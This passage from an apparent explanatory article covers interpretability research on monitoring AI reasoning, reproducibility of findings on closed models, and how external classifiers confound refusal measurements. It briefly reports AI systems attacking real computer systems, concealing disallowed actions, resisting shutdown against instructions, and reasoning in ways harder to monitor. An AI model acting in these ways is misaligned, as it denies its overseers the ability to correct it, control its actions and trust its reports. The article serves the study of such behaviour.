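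Anthropic's announcement came a year later, on 3 December 2026. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about what safety work now requires. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, so there are more incidents to investigate.

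The two teams have similar priorities, but Anthropic's reasons weaken part of DeepMind's case for simple methods. Reading Gemini's reasoning worked because the relevant confusion was written there. As models do more of their thinking without writing it down, researchers will more often have to look at the activations. That increases the need for feature-level tools but doesn't make a complete dictionary of features any more achievable. Lindsey says the Anthropic team's new priorities still include basic research on how models think and generalise.

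### What outsiders can repeat

People outside the companies can rarely check these findings, because the public interface to a closed model usually returns only text, not activations. Even if a company published the directions or latents it had found, outsiders could not measure them on a new prompt without the model's activations.

The same barrier exists between companies. After DeepMind's study of Gemini, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when told in the prompt that shutdown took priority. Nanda and colleagues could only speculate about why, because the models are closed. Sometimes outsiders can't even reproduce the behaviour that a company has explained. The experiment in which Opus 4.6 favoured rewarded numbers depends on small details of how the model runs, and it doesn't seem to replicate through the public interface.

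Outsiders can test the methods on open models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and several trained NLAs. The reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, which is within reach of many university groups. Describing every token of a long conversation would be slow, though. Anthropic has also released code and a demonstration on an open Qwen model for the J++ lens. This newer tool uses one linear map per layer to read out concepts from the middle of a model.

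Outsiders could use such tools to test whether NLA descriptions of refusal are accurate in Gemma. If they are, similar descriptions of Claude would be more credible, but any particular one could still be wrong, because the two models differ in size, training and how well their NLAs work.

### Refusals from outside the model

An outsider using a closed system may not be able to tell whether the model itself refused. A separate classifier, like those that protect Claude Fable 5.1, may have blocked a request that the model would have answered.

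The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. The company tests closed models through their developers' own interfaces and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. This suits the index's aim of showing what a motivated person could get from each model, but it means that external filters can affect the scores of closed models and not those of open ones. The article therefore treats refusals by the interface separately from refusals by the model. A difference in overall score between closed and open models is not evidence that their refusal features differ.

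Suppose a filter blocks 80 of 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses 14 of the 20 that get through. An outsider sees 94 refusals. If the developer removed the model's refusal feature and the model stopped refusing altogether, the outsider would still see 80. To the outsider, the feature would seem to account for only 14 of the 94 refusals, even though it accounted for all of the model's own refusals. To find out what the feature does, the developer would have to run the experiment with the filter switched off.

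The boundary is less clear when the filter is a probe that reads the model's own activations. The model's features then help explain why the system blocked the request. They still don't explain a refusal by the model, because the model might have been about to answer.
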